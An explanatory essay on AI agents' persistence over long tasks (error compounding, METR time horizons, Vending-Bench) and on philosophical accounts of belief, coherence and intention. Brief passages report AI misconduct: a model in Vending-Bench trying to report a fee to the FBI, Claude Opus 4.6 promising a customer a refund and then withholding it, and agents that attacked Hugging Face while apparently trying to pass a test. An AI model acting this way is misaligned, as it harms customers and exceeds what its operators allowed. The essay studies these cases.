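An agent that gets better at recovering from lapses can finish far more tasks, even if it lapses as often as before. A novelist who stops to read her email twenty times a day can still finish her book if she keeps coming back to it. Long tasks therefore require an agent to avoid lapses or recover from them, and counting only the lapses would underestimate what the agent can do.

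Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula. If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the agent never corrects itself, the number of steps it can complete with probability *s* is about

*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Length at which the chance of success drops below half |
|---|---|---|
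| 90% | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 steps |

Small gains in reliability can produce large gains in capability. Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% would look trivial on a test of single steps, but it lets the agent complete tasks ten times longer.

The formula assumes that errors are independent and equally likely at every step. If they cluster, the same average error rate can give a different success rate. Suppose an agent makes no errors in half its attempts and errs on 2% of steps in the other half. Its average error rate is still 1%, but it completes 57% of its 100-step tasks instead of 37%. Different rounds of checks can also miss the same errors. A second round would raise the success rate from 90% to 99% if it caught nine in ten of the remaining errors, but it would have no effect if it missed all the errors that the first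 round missed.

Sinha and colleagues tested whether language models' errors are independent by giving models a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half its runs. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns.

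The models became less accurate as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones and varied how many were wrong. The more mistakes the record contained, the more likely a model was to make another at turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect when the record was clean, but they also got worse as the number of errors rose. The researchers suggest this happens because models learn to continue a text in the most likely way, and a record full of mistakes is most likely to continue with another one.

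This effect harms agents that rely on recovering from errors, since each error they miss makes another more likely. It doesn't change the chance of a flawless run, because it begins only after the first error.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering didn't have this problem. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The training that rewards such models for success may have weakened their tendency to continue a pattern of mistakes. They also reasoned about each turn without referring to their earlier answers. But Sinha and colleagues counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number properly, even to a wrong total, so the result shows that earlier mistakes didn't make new ones more likely, but it doesn't show that the models corrected them.

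### How long a task can models finish?

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures the length of a task by how long a human expert takes to do it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. Models usually finish tasks several times faster than people, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that a model can work for two hours. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR usually pays skilled professionals to do each task, runs each model on it six times, and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the human time.

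Most of the tasks involve software. Each must be a connected piece of work, which makes time horizons relevant to persistence. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each do one.

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at about 110 minutes and found that the longest horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that by November 2026 publicly available models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling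 about every 3.6 months.

The trend in time horizons is clearer than any single estimate. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours on METR's older tasks, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Few of those tasks were long enough to challenge the model, and METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the results with different assumptions about the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

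The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people does not always add the same difficulty for models. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people half an hour were barely harder for AI than tasks taking two minutes. Moving from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier for models than moving from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks.

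A time horizon also depends on skill, because long tasks often contain harder steps. GPT-5's horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR found that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been a coin toss, six attempts at a task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time. So many of the failures probably came from something the model couldn't do, rather than from a lapse that might have happened on any task.

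The horizons also come from tasks with a clear test of success, which an agent can use to check its work. The same METR update included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI evaluations for METR, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations useful. That may show a lack of judgement rather than a lack of persistence, but an agent that can't tell whether its last step helped will find it harder to correct its course.

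### Running a vending machine

Researchers can test persistence more directly by making every step easy and the task very long. In Backlund and Petersson's *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model must run a simulated vending machine business for months of simulated time. It orders stock, sets prices, collects the takings and pays a small daily fee.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that collapsed. Some models forgot orders or misread delivery dates, then went into long digressions and rarely recovered. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided to close the business after a delivery mix-up. When the daily fee continued, it treated the charge as a crime and tried to report it to the FBI. The collapses didn't coincide with the model's working memory filling up, so a lack of space can't easily explain them. The models could do each part of the job, as their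 good runs showed, but they couldn't be relied on to keep doing it.

Andon Labs, the company behind the test, later released a second version that lasts a simulated year and starts with $500. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 finished with about $8,000 on average, compared with about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, the previous leader. Its greater persistence in pursuing profit improved its score but hurt a customer, to whom it promised a refund that it then decided not to send.

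Boddy and Joseph object that tests of AI agents don't separate agency from intelligence, and their objection applies to *Vending-Bench* too. An agent could end up with a low bank balance because it is bad at arithmetic or because it stopped trying to run the business.

### Ability or commitment?

Two measures of goal-directedness bear on this problem. The first, from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), is how much better an observer can predict an agent's choices by assuming that it pursues a given utility function, more or less reliably, than by assuming that it chooses at random.

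Imagine a walker who comes to a series of junctions, each with one road to Cardiff and one road elsewhere. She takes the Cardiff road 80% of the time. An observer who assumes that she wants to reach Cardiff, but sometimes goes wrong, can give that road a probability of 0.8. An observer who assumes that she chooses at random gives it 0.5. The first observer's average advantage, in bits of information, is

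0.8 × log₂(0.8 / 0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2 / 0.5) ≈ 0.28

A walker who always took the Cardiff road would score 1 at each junction, and one who tossed a coin would score 0. The scores add up, so a hundred junctions provide far more evidence of a goal than one. An observer who doesn't know the goal can try many utility functions and keep the one that best predicts the walker's choices. As with choice consistency, the observer must limit which functions count, or any regular behaviour will seem to have a goal.

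This measure can't show why the walker goes wrong. Suppose one walker reads every signpost correctly but follows the prettier road a fifth of the time. Another always tries to reach Cardiff but is short-sighted and misreads a fifth of the signs. Both take the Cardiff road 80% of the time, so both score 0.28.

Everitt and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead ask how fully a model uses the abilities it has. They test the abilities separately, predict how well the model would do if it used them fully, and compare this with how well it actually does. In simplified form,

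goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

If the walker who likes pretty roads used her full ability, she would take the Cardiff road every time, so she scores (80 − 50) / (100 − 50) = 0.6. The short-sighted walker could do no better than 80%, so she scores (80 − 50) / (80 − 50) = 1. Better glasses would help only the short-sighted walker.

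Everitt and colleagues tested models on tasks with building blocks, such as building the tallest tower possible after measuring the blocks with an imprecise tool. A model isn't using its full ability if it knows how to measure each block several times and average the results, but measures each one only once before building. Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Their goal-directedness scores were fairly consistent across tasks and differed from their performance scores, which suggests the measure captures something other than skill. Telling the models to try harder had only a moderate effect.

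But the method works only if the separate tests cover every ability the task requires. In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the models adding up numbers were almost perfect at a single step but unreliable after 15. Researchers who based their predictions on single steps would attribute the shortfall to a lack of commitment, although nothing suggests that the models had stopped trying to add. Keeping track of a long task is also an ability, and researchers can't test it in a short exercise. Everitt's measure is therefore best at identifying a lack of commitment in short tasks, where persistence matters least.

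### One task or one goal?

Even perfect persistence within tasks wouldn't show that an agent has a goal of its own. A removal firm can work carefully all Monday to move one family into a house and all Tuesday to move another family out of it, without caring who lives there. Similarly, a model might spend the equivalent of 27 hours repairing one company's software and then, in a new conversation, help a rival replace it. The argument from long tasks requires only that the agent keep the same aim until the task is finished.

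Boddy and Joseph's proposal for regulating AI agents relies on a similar distinction, between goal persistence and *preference rigidity*, which is how far a system keeps the same preferences and habits of decision from one task to another. They suggest that an agent in charge of critical infrastructure could have high goal persistence and low preference rigidity. Nobody has yet shown that developers can adjust the two separately, as Boddy and Joseph hope to do by altering a model's internal activity, but the argument from long tasks doesn't rule it out.

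A single lasting goal gives an agent the best reason to finish its tasks when they all serve that goal. When they don't, it can make the agent less persistent, because the agent might abandon a task as soon as a better opportunity appeared. An agent without a lasting goal is not necessarily safe. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were apparently only trying to pass a test.

Some of an agent's persistence may also come from the software around the model. METR runs each model inside a *scaffold*, a program that gives it tools and lets it repeatedly act and see the result. METR chooses a scaffold that suits the model and adjusts it on practice tasks. A scaffold can also store notes and show the model the original instructions at every step. Sinha and colleagues reduced the spread of errors in ordinary models by removing earlier turns from what the models saw.

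A travel agent who forgets everything overnight may well still get a customer to Cardiff by June if she reads a card each morning that states this goal and lists the bookings so far. But she depends on the card to keep to the goal. If someone replaces "Cardiff" with "Bangkok" during the night, she will work just as hard on the new journey and never notice the change. People depend on diaries and colleagues in the same way, though most would notice if someone rewrote their plans.

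A good scaffold isn't enough by itself. The models in the first version of *Vending-Bench* could write and search notes, but some of their runs still collapsed. Notes help only if the model reads them, believes them and can work out what to do next. When METR moved to new testing software and a larger set of tasks in January 2026, its new time horizon estimates for 14 models mostly fell within the old margins of error, which suggests that the estimates don't depend heavily on one set-up.

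## Agency as interpretation: how much inconsistency belief and desire can bear

An agent that keeps contradicting itself may do its work badly, and some philosophers think that something whose behaviour is inconsistent enough has no beliefs or desires at all. By the standard account of action, it then can't act intentionally. These philosophers hold a view called interpretationism, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett did most to develop. It says that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in ways that are well explained by attributing them.

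*Minimal Rationality* (Cherniak 1981) illustrates this kind of explanation with a Sherlock Holmes story. Holmes wants to find a photograph that his opponent has hidden. While she is in the next room, he has Watson throw in a smoke bomb and shout "fire", and she runs to the photograph. Holmes can predict this without knowing anything about her brain. He assumes that she wants to keep the photograph, believes fire would destroy it, and will do what makes sense given that desire and belief. Without the last assumption, he could not use the other two to predict what she will do.

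Dennett called this method the *intentional stance*, and it works on some machines too. Someone playing against a chess computer can't follow the currents in its circuits, but she can predict many of its moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules. For Dennett, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is a system with beliefs and desires. List (2025), in *Can AI systems have free will?*, quotes this criterion but treats successful prediction only as evidence of agency, much as the success of theories that assume gravity is evidence that gravity exists. If attributing beliefs to an incoherent system doesn't help to predict its behaviour, Dennett's criterion implies that it has none, whereas on List's version we only lack one kind of evidence that it has any.

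### What Davidson took from Ramsey

Davidson reached a similar view through decision theory. If a traveller turns down a standby ticket to Cardiff, she may dislike Cardiff, or she may think the ticket won't get her there. An observer who sees only her choice can't tell which. In the 1920s Frank Ramsey worked out how to find both her desires and her beliefs from a larger set of choices:

1. Find an event that she considers as likely as not. Suppose she prefers Cardiff to Amsterdam. One ticket takes her to Cardiff if it rains tomorrow and to Amsterdam if it stays dry, and another does the reverse. If she doesn't mind which ticket she gets, and doesn't care about the rain itself, she must think rain has an even chance.
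2. Use that event to measure her desires. Give Amsterdam a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1. If she likes Dublin exactly as much as an even chance of Cardiff or Amsterdam, its utility is ½. If she likes Bangkok exactly as much as an even chance of Cardiff or Dublin, its utility is ¾.
3. Use her desires to measure her other beliefs. Suppose she likes Bangkok exactly as much as a ticket that takes her to Cardiff if a rail strike ends by Friday and to Amsterdam if it doesn't. She must then think there is a 75% chance that the strike will end in time.

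The method works only if her preferences are coherent. If they are circular, no utilities fit them, and the observer can't work out what she thinks about the strike either. Davidson concluded that an observer can't first discover what people want and believe and then check whether it is coherent, because the observer has to assume a good deal of coherence to discover it. In a passage that Cherniak quotes, Davidson doubted that anything could clearly show that a man had circular preferences at a single time. He wrote that we can make sense of a preference only "against a background of coherent attitudes".

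Language adds a third unknown, meaning, because whether someone agrees with a sentence depends on both what she believes and what she takes the sentence to mean. An interpreter learning her language from scratch must therefore assume that she is mostly consistent and mostly right about what is in front of her, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. If the interpreter allowed her any number of absurd beliefs, almost any translation would fit what she said.

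Davidson knew that people often fall short of Ramsey's theory. In *Psychology as Philosophy* (1974), he described an experiment in which people chose between the same options in session after session. Their early choices contained circles, which gradually disappeared even though the experimenters withheld the winnings until the end. Davidson concluded that a theory that assumes fixed preferences couldn't predict behaviour accurately. The experiment also shows that someone can make circular choices for a while and still be easy to interpret.

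### Irrationality in a largely rational mind

In *Paradoxes of Irrationality* (1982), Davidson discussed a man who trips over a branch in a park and throws it into a hedge so that nobody else will trip. On the tram home, he worries that the branch may be sticking out of the hedge. He gets off, goes back and returns the branch to its original place on the path.

Each action makes some sense, because the man has a reason for it. His return is irrational if he thinks that, all things considered, it isn't worth the trouble, and also holds the principle that he should act on such judgements. His wish to move the branch then causes him to ignore that principle, but it isn't a reason to ignore it.

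Davidson compared this to a woman who grows a beautiful flower so that her neighbour will visit her garden. Her wish causes the visit, but the neighbour's reason for coming is to see the flower. Davidson suggested that a mind can have largely consistent parts that affect one another in this way. An observer can then explain the man's lapse while still assuming that he is mostly rational. The lapse counts as irrational only because so much else about him makes sense.

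### From incoherence to the absence of agency

Interpretationism supplies an argument that a sufficiently incoherent system is not an agent:

1. Something has beliefs and desires only if attributing them explains its behaviour well.
2. They explain its behaviour well only if they are largely coherent and the behaviour largely fits them.
3. This system's behaviour doesn't fit any largely coherent set of beliefs and desires.
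4. So this system has no beliefs or desires.
5. Acting intentionally requires beliefs and desires.
6. So this system doesn't act intentionally.

The conclusions follow from the premises, but the argument depends heavily on the word "largely". If premise 2 required perfect coherence, the argument would show that no human has ever believed anything. With the weaker requirement, premise 3 becomes hard to establish. The woman who keeps buying and tearing up tickets to Cardiff seems hopelessly incoherent about her journey, but ordinary beliefs and desires still explain why she finds the ticket office, pays with money and steps round the other passengers. A few circular choices threaten an agent's agency even less. Premise 5 also leaves room for simple organisms that act without beliefs.

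### Stich's objection

The philosopher Stephen Stich argued in *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (1981) that we readily attribute beliefs to irrational people. When psychologists find that people reason badly about probability, they conclude that these people have mistaken beliefs rather than no beliefs at all. If the intentional stance applied only to perfectly rational creatures, it wouldn't apply to us. Stich thought that we describe other minds by comparing them with our own, and that this gets harder the less they resemble ours.

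In his reply, *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981), Dennett considered a boy who sells lemonade for 12 cents a glass. A customer gives him a quarter, and he hands back 11 cents instead of 13. The mistake is obvious, but it is unclear which false belief to attribute to him. He might think that 25 minus 12 is 11, that a glass costs 14 cents, or that he has handed over 13 cents. Each belief would explain the wrong change, but each also predicts other things he may not do, such as giving the wrong answer when asked to subtract 12 from 25. Dennett thought there might be no fact about exactly what the boy believed at that moment. To explain the slip, we may have to look at how his mind does arithmetic. We can be much more confident that he believes he is selling lemonade and owes the customer change, because most of what he does makes sense given those beliefs.

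Dennett also denied ever equating rationality with perfect logic. This protects his view from Stich's objection but makes it harder to apply, since no one can show that a particular system falls below an unstated standard. Stich is right that belief survives a great many errors, and Dennett has a good explanation for this, that the errors are surrounded by sensible behaviour.

### Minimal rationality

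Cherniak tried to state the missing standard. He argued that having beliefs must require some rationality, but not perfect rationality. If it required none, a believer might do anything, and we could not predict people's behaviour from their beliefs, as we do. If it required perfect rationality, the theory would apply to no finite creature. On his standard, an agent must attempt some, but not necessarily all, of the actions that would tend to satisfy its desires if its beliefs were true. It must also avoid enough of the actions that wouldn't. Without this second condition, a creature that behaved at random would qualify, because it would eventually do something to suit any desire.

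Similar conditions apply to reasoning. Someone who believes that the dam will break if it rains, that it is raining, and that she is standing below the dam should conclude that she is in danger. If she never drew any such conclusion, however useful, she wouldn't have those beliefs. She must also remove some of the contradictions among her beliefs, but she need not remove all of them.

Dennett had asked what could set a standard of rationality below perfection, and warned that as irrationality mounts, "our grounds for ascribing any beliefs at all wanes". Cherniak answered that the standard depends on the creature's psychology. It doesn't count against a person if she fails to draw a conclusion that would take longer than the life of the universe, but it does if she fails to draw an easy one, especially when she has all the relevant beliefs in mind at once. For example, a trumpeter who is thinking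 both that the landlord gets angry when she plays and that she is playing can hardly fail to conclude that he will be angry.

People often fail to bring their beliefs together, though, as Cherniak (1983) emphasises in a paper on human memory. In one of his examples, a man lights a match to see whether a petrol tank is empty. He knows that a flame can ignite petrol, but fails to recall it when it matters.

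*The Universality of Logic* (Evnine, 2001) argues, against Cherniak, that there are some logical inferences that no rational creature could find too difficult. Cherniak had left open whether the most obvious inferences were necessary for belief. Even if they are, a creature could draw them all and still have many inconsistent beliefs, because most contradictions are harder to spot.

### Why full consistency is out of reach

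Cherniak later made a famous calculation about the difficulty of spotting them. The simplest way to test whether a set of beliefs is consistent is to write out a truth table, which lists every combination of truth and falsehood for the basic statements involved. The beliefs are consistent if at least one line makes them all true. Two statements need four lines, ten need 1,024, and *n* need 2ⁿ. Cherniak imagined a computer that could check each line in the time light takes to cross a proton, and let it run for 20 billion years, then an estimate of the age of the universe. It still couldn't finish the table for 138 independent statements, which has

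2¹³⁸ ≈ 3.5 × 10⁴¹ lines.

Doubling the computer's speed would let it handle only one more statement, and any adult has far more than 138 beliefs.

The calculation shows that truth tables are far too slow, but there are faster methods. How much faster they can get is a question for complexity theory, the study of how the work needed to solve a problem grows with its size. The Exponential Time Hypothesis would have strongly supported Cherniak's point. It stated that, in the worst cases, every method of solving a standard version of the consistency problem takes exponentially more time as the number of statements grows. But an AI system at OpenAI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026, so Cherniak's point can't rest on it. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that the result came with a machine-checked proof and that researchers found simpler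 proofs within days.

The refutation doesn't make consistency easy to test. Suppose, for illustration, that the number of steps needed to test *n* statements grew as 2 to the power of √*n*. Testing 138 statements would take only about 3,400 steps, but testing a million would take 2¹⁰⁰⁰, which is beyond any computer. Nobody knows whether some method can do this in a number of steps that grows like a fixed power of *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. This question is one form of the P versus NP problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* reports that many people regard the conjecture that P and NP differ as the most fundamental in theoretical computer science.

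Even a fast method would leave much of Cherniak's case intact. Truth tables can't handle beliefs about all or some things of a kind, such as the belief that every even number has some property. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed that no program can decide in every case whether such beliefs are consistent. Cherniak originally made a simpler argument, that every belief has infinitely many consequences, so nobody could draw them all. Trying to do so, or checking all one's beliefs for contradictions, would also take time from more urgent things, such as escaping a house fire.

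### Beliefs as inner representations

Other philosophers reject the first premise of the argument from incoherence. Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a belief is an inner state that represents the world as being a certain way and plays a suitable part in reasoning and action. Such states can conflict and still exist, just as a diary can contain two appointments for the same hour. The traveller might have one memory that the visa office closes at four and another that it closes at five, and rely on the first when planning her day and the second when giving a friend directions. A representationalist can accept that she has both beliefs, whereas an interpretationist has to find the beliefs that make best sense of her behaviour as a whole.

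Even representationalism requires some consistency, because an inner state that never affected what a person did or thought wouldn't be a belief. According to Goldstein's *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, Fodor also required the states to interact in ways that mostly follow the rules of logic. So representationalism allows more contradictions than interpretationism does, but it still limits how disordered these states can be.

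### Must next-word predictors have circular preferences?

Goldstein argues that language models can't be fully coherent because of the way they produce text. A model assigns a probability to each word that might come next. The software around it then either picks the most probable word or draws one at random according to the probabilities. The argument makes two assumptions about these probabilities in an ideally rational model:

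- They respect meaning. For example, the probability of "yes" after "Is it true?" equals the probability of "no" after "Is it false?"
- They are spread over several views about what is likely or preferable, instead of being concentrated on one.

Suppose a model has to choose between cities, and its probabilities are spread over four rankings. The probabilities in this table are Goldstein's, with cities in place of his letters.

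| Ranking, best first | Probability | Cardiff or Bangkok? | Bangkok or Amsterdam? | Amsterdam or Cardiff? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff, Bangkok, Amsterdam | 40% | Cardiff | Bangkok | Cardiff |
| Bangkok, Amsterdam, Cardiff | 20% | Bangkok | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Amsterdam, Cardiff, Bangkok | 20% | Cardiff | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
| Amsterdam, Bangkok, Cardiff | 20% | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Amsterdam |
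| Most probable answer | | Cardiff (60%) | Bangkok (60%) | Amsterdam (60%) |

Every ranking is consistent, but the most probable answers form a cycle, as majority votes sometimes do. If the model answered each question separately and would pay a little for whichever city it chose, a dealer could use it as a money pump.

The model's forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose two horses, Comet and Daisy, are in the same race, and the model is unsure which of three forecasts is right.

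| Forecast | Probability that it is right | Comet wins | Daisy wins | One of them wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second | 30% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third | 30% | 20% | 10% | 30% |

When asked about each horse separately, the model gives the most probable answer, which is 30% for Comet and 40% for Daisy. When asked whether one of them will win, it answers 30%, because the two forecasts that give this figure have a combined probability of 60%. At those prices, it would pay $30 for a ticket worth $100 if Comet wins and $40 for a similar ticket on Daisy, and it would sell for $30 a ticket worth $100 if either horse wins. The payouts cancel whatever happens in the race, so it loses $40. A person with the same doubts could avoid this loss by taking the weighted average of the forecasts instead of choosing the most probable answer to each question. Her answers would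 be 21% for Comet, 25% for Daisy and 46% for either, which add up correctly.

The examples work, but they don't show that every next-word predictor must have circular preferences. If one ranking has more than half the probability, the most probable answer to every question will follow it. Even if none does, the rankings have to disagree in a particular way to produce a circle. When the software draws answers at random, two different rankings aren't always enough, although Goldstein claims they are. If the rankings differ only in whether Cardiff comes just above or just below Bangkok, the answers can't form a circle of three cities, though the model may still fail repeat consistency by choosing Cardiff one minute and Bangkok the next.

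How often real models have circular preferences therefore depends on how uncertain they are. Goldstein expects them to stay uncertain, because people write conflicting things about most subjects and training penalises overconfident predictions. But developers also train models on feedback about their answers, which can make one answer far more probable than the rest. In the experiment by Mazeika's team, uncertainty rarely led the largest models to have circular preferences, which appeared in fewer than 1% of the sets of three options tested.

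Goldstein considers several ways to escape the argument. A model that can see its earlier answers in a conversation can keep its later ones consistent with them, and he accepts that this removes the obstacle in principle. A model might also give up the first assumption. Suppose it assigns a 40% probability to "yes" for each of two statements that can't both be true, and so answers "no" to both. It could then also answer "no" when asked whether either is true, even though its own probabilities imply an 80% chance that the right answer is "yes". Goldstein replies that this would make it worse at predicting text, because people who accept one of the statements usually also accept that at least one is true. He leaves open whether a model could use such a method across a whole language.

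### Do incoherent answers rule out beliefs?

Goldstein doesn't think that a few circular preferences would prevent a system from having beliefs and desires, since people may have circular preferences too. He imagines a creature that does what best satisfies its desires 95% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Beliefs and desires still best explain its behaviour. They also explain most of what people do, provided we add a list of specific biases. Goldstein doubts that either kind of explanation suits a language model, because its word probabilities explain its answers better.

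This is the weakest step in his argument. The probabilities describe only the last stage of the process, and they need explaining too. Suppose a model is repairing a program and gives a high probability to the command that runs the tests. That probability doesn't explain why the command was likely just after the model had changed the code. It may help to add that the model is trying to repair the program and doesn't yet know whether the change worked. List makes the general point that a correct description of a system's algorithm doesn't rule out a correct description of the system as an agent, just as a description of someone's neurons doesn't show that she had no reason to vote. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, call it a "redescription fallacy" to infer that models only predict words because their first stage of training rewards prediction. That inference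 ignores later training and confuses the task that shaped a system with everything the system can do.

A model might also have coherent beliefs that its answers fail to express. Researchers can estimate from a model's internal activity whether it represents a sentence as true. Goldstein replies that these states don't function as beliefs, because a person's beliefs combine with her desires to produce an action, whereas a model's probabilities produce words without any desire involved. He concedes that a model could in principle contain beliefs and desires that controlled its probabilities, but its answers would still lack the coherence that many theories of belief require.

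Goldstein has also presented evidence on the other side. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, he and Benjamin Levinstein argue that language models do represent the world. They discuss an experiment in which researchers trained a small model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. From the model's internal activity, the researchers could work out whether each square was black, white or empty with an error rate of 1.7%. A representationalist would want to know whether such states also guide what a model does.

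For an interpretationist, the best evidence that models have beliefs and desires comes from those that write software. These models divide a job into parts, run tests and change their plans when something fails, and Goldstein and Levinstein think beliefs, desires and intentions naturally explain this behaviour. But users set the models' goals, and the models often start each session with no memory of the last. Small changes in wording can also alter their behaviour, which Goldstein and Levinstein consider potentially the most serious threat to the idea that they have beliefs and desires. One possible reply is that a single stable goal, such as pleasing the user, explains the varied behaviour. This could be right, but it needs testing, because almost any answer a model gives could be an attempt to please someone. Goldstein and Levinstein conclude that whether these models have beliefs and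 desires remains an open question.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) distinguish being irrational, which means falling short of the standards of rationality, from being arational, which means that those standards don't apply. A toaster is arational, and they argue that a model trained only to continue text is too, because its internal states are supposed to match the text, whether or not the text is true. If the text contains contradictions, the model should reproduce them. But when developers also train a model to be truthful, its internal states can acquire the aim of being true, and may then count as beliefs.

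To measure how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues ask it whether the statement is true and compare the probabilities of its possible answers:

strength of belief = probability of agreeing / (probability of agreeing + probability of disagreeing)

If a model has a 60% chance of agreeing, a 20% chance of disagreeing and otherwise avoids the question, its strength of belief is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 0.75.

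An agent that aims at the truth has a reason to keep its strengths of belief coherent. Suppose it gives a strength of 0.6 both to the statement that it will rain and to the statement that it won't. If we score each belief by its squared distance from 1 when the statement is true and from 0 when it is false, the total is 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. If the agent gave each statement 0.5, the total would be 0.50 either way, so its beliefs would be closer to the truth. The philosopher James Joyce proved in 1998 that any strengths of belief that break the rules of probability have a coherent alternative that is closer to the truth whatever happens.

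On this account, a truthfully trained model can be irrational when it contradicts itself only because it has beliefs. In the argument from incoherence, the same contradictions are evidence that the model has no beliefs. Goldstein would object that Hofweber's numbers don't guide action in the way beliefs do. But he suggests that behaving coherently as often as people do might be enough for a model to have beliefs and desires. Researchers could test whether models are that coherent by giving them and people the same questions.

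## Agency as planning: what inconsistent intentions undermine

An account of agency based only on beliefs and desires leaves out the decisions people have already made, which they rely on every day. In *Two Faces of Intention* (1984), Bratman points out that someone can reasonably want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper, even if she knows she can't do both, but she makes a mistake if she *intends* to do both. He therefore argues that intentions are a separate kind of state with their own standards of coherence, not just combinations of beliefs and desires.

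### What intentions are for

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons for deciding in advance. Thinking takes time, and people may not have enough time when they need to act. They also need to coordinate with one another and with their own later actions.

His example is his intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. The intention gives him a problem, since he needs a way to get to the airport. Together with his other plans, it also rules out some solutions. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting an old friend then. That leaves a taxi or a bus, and he chooses between them by comparing cost and convenience.

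On Bratman's account, intentions can support planning only if they meet certain standards. A person's plans must be consistent with one another and with their beliefs, or they won't be able to carry them all out. They must also settle on the means in time. Someone who intends to catch a flight, for example, must decide how to get to the airport before it is too late to make the flight. An intention can also settle a choice between equally attractive options, such as the hay and water in the case of Buridan's ass.

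The standards need exceptions. The traveller who needs a visa to reach Cardiff doesn't have to intend to apply for one if her employer will do it anyway. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, similarly revises the demand for consistent intentions to allow for cases where people seem to have inconsistent intentions without being irrational.

The demand for consistency also doesn't cover everything an agent tries to do. Bratman imagines an ambidextrous player with two video games, one for each hand. Each game has a target that is hard to hit, and the machines shut down if he is about to hit both. Suppose he has a 30% chance with each hand. If he plays both games, his chance of hitting exactly one target is

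2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42

It can make sense for someone to try to hit each of two targets even though he knows he can't hit both. If he hits the first, he does so intentionally. But Bratman argues that he can't have intended to hit it, because he would then have intended to hit the second as well, and it would have been irrational to intend both. He must have intended something weaker, such as to try.

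A company that pays two teams to develop rival designs, knowing that it will sell only one, is in the same position. The company has a consistent plan, though it might look like a hot mess to an observer who saw only the two teams.

### Sticking to a plan

Plans would also be useless if people reconsidered them all the time. Suppose someone is walking to the theatre and learns that a string quartet is playing nearby. She would enjoy the quartet slightly more, but switching would mean checking the times, finding the hall and phoning the friend who is waiting for her. If the trouble outweighs the extra enjoyment, she should keep walking, even though she would have chosen the quartet if she had been deciding from scratch.

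People can't work out every time whether a plan is worth reconsidering, because working that out also takes time. Bratman thinks they mostly rely on habits that determine when they reconsider. If those habits serve someone well in the long run, it can be reasonable for her to keep a plan that she would have dropped if she had thought about it again.

The obvious objection is that this is plan-worship. If she stops to think and sees that switching would be better despite the trouble, carrying on seems stubborn. Bratman accepts this, and limits his defence to cases in which people keep their plans without deliberating. The philosopher Edward McClennen proposed a version without this limit. Bratman considers his own version better for people, but suspects that McClennen's might suit AI researchers designing a planner with limited resources.

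The traveller who keeps buying tickets and tearing them up can't sublet her flat or arrange for her aunt to meet her, but she still buys each ticket intentionally. In *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*, a review of Bratman's later essays, Millgram notes that Bratman allows for agents who don't plan at all. On Bratman's account, inconsistent intentions undermine planning, and with it most of what people achieve over months and years, but not agency itself.

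### Korsgaard's stronger claim

Christine Korsgaard thinks more is at stake. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), she argues that a movement is my action only if I as a whole cause it, rather than some impulse in me. People have many impulses, so they have to unify themselves by choosing their actions on principle.

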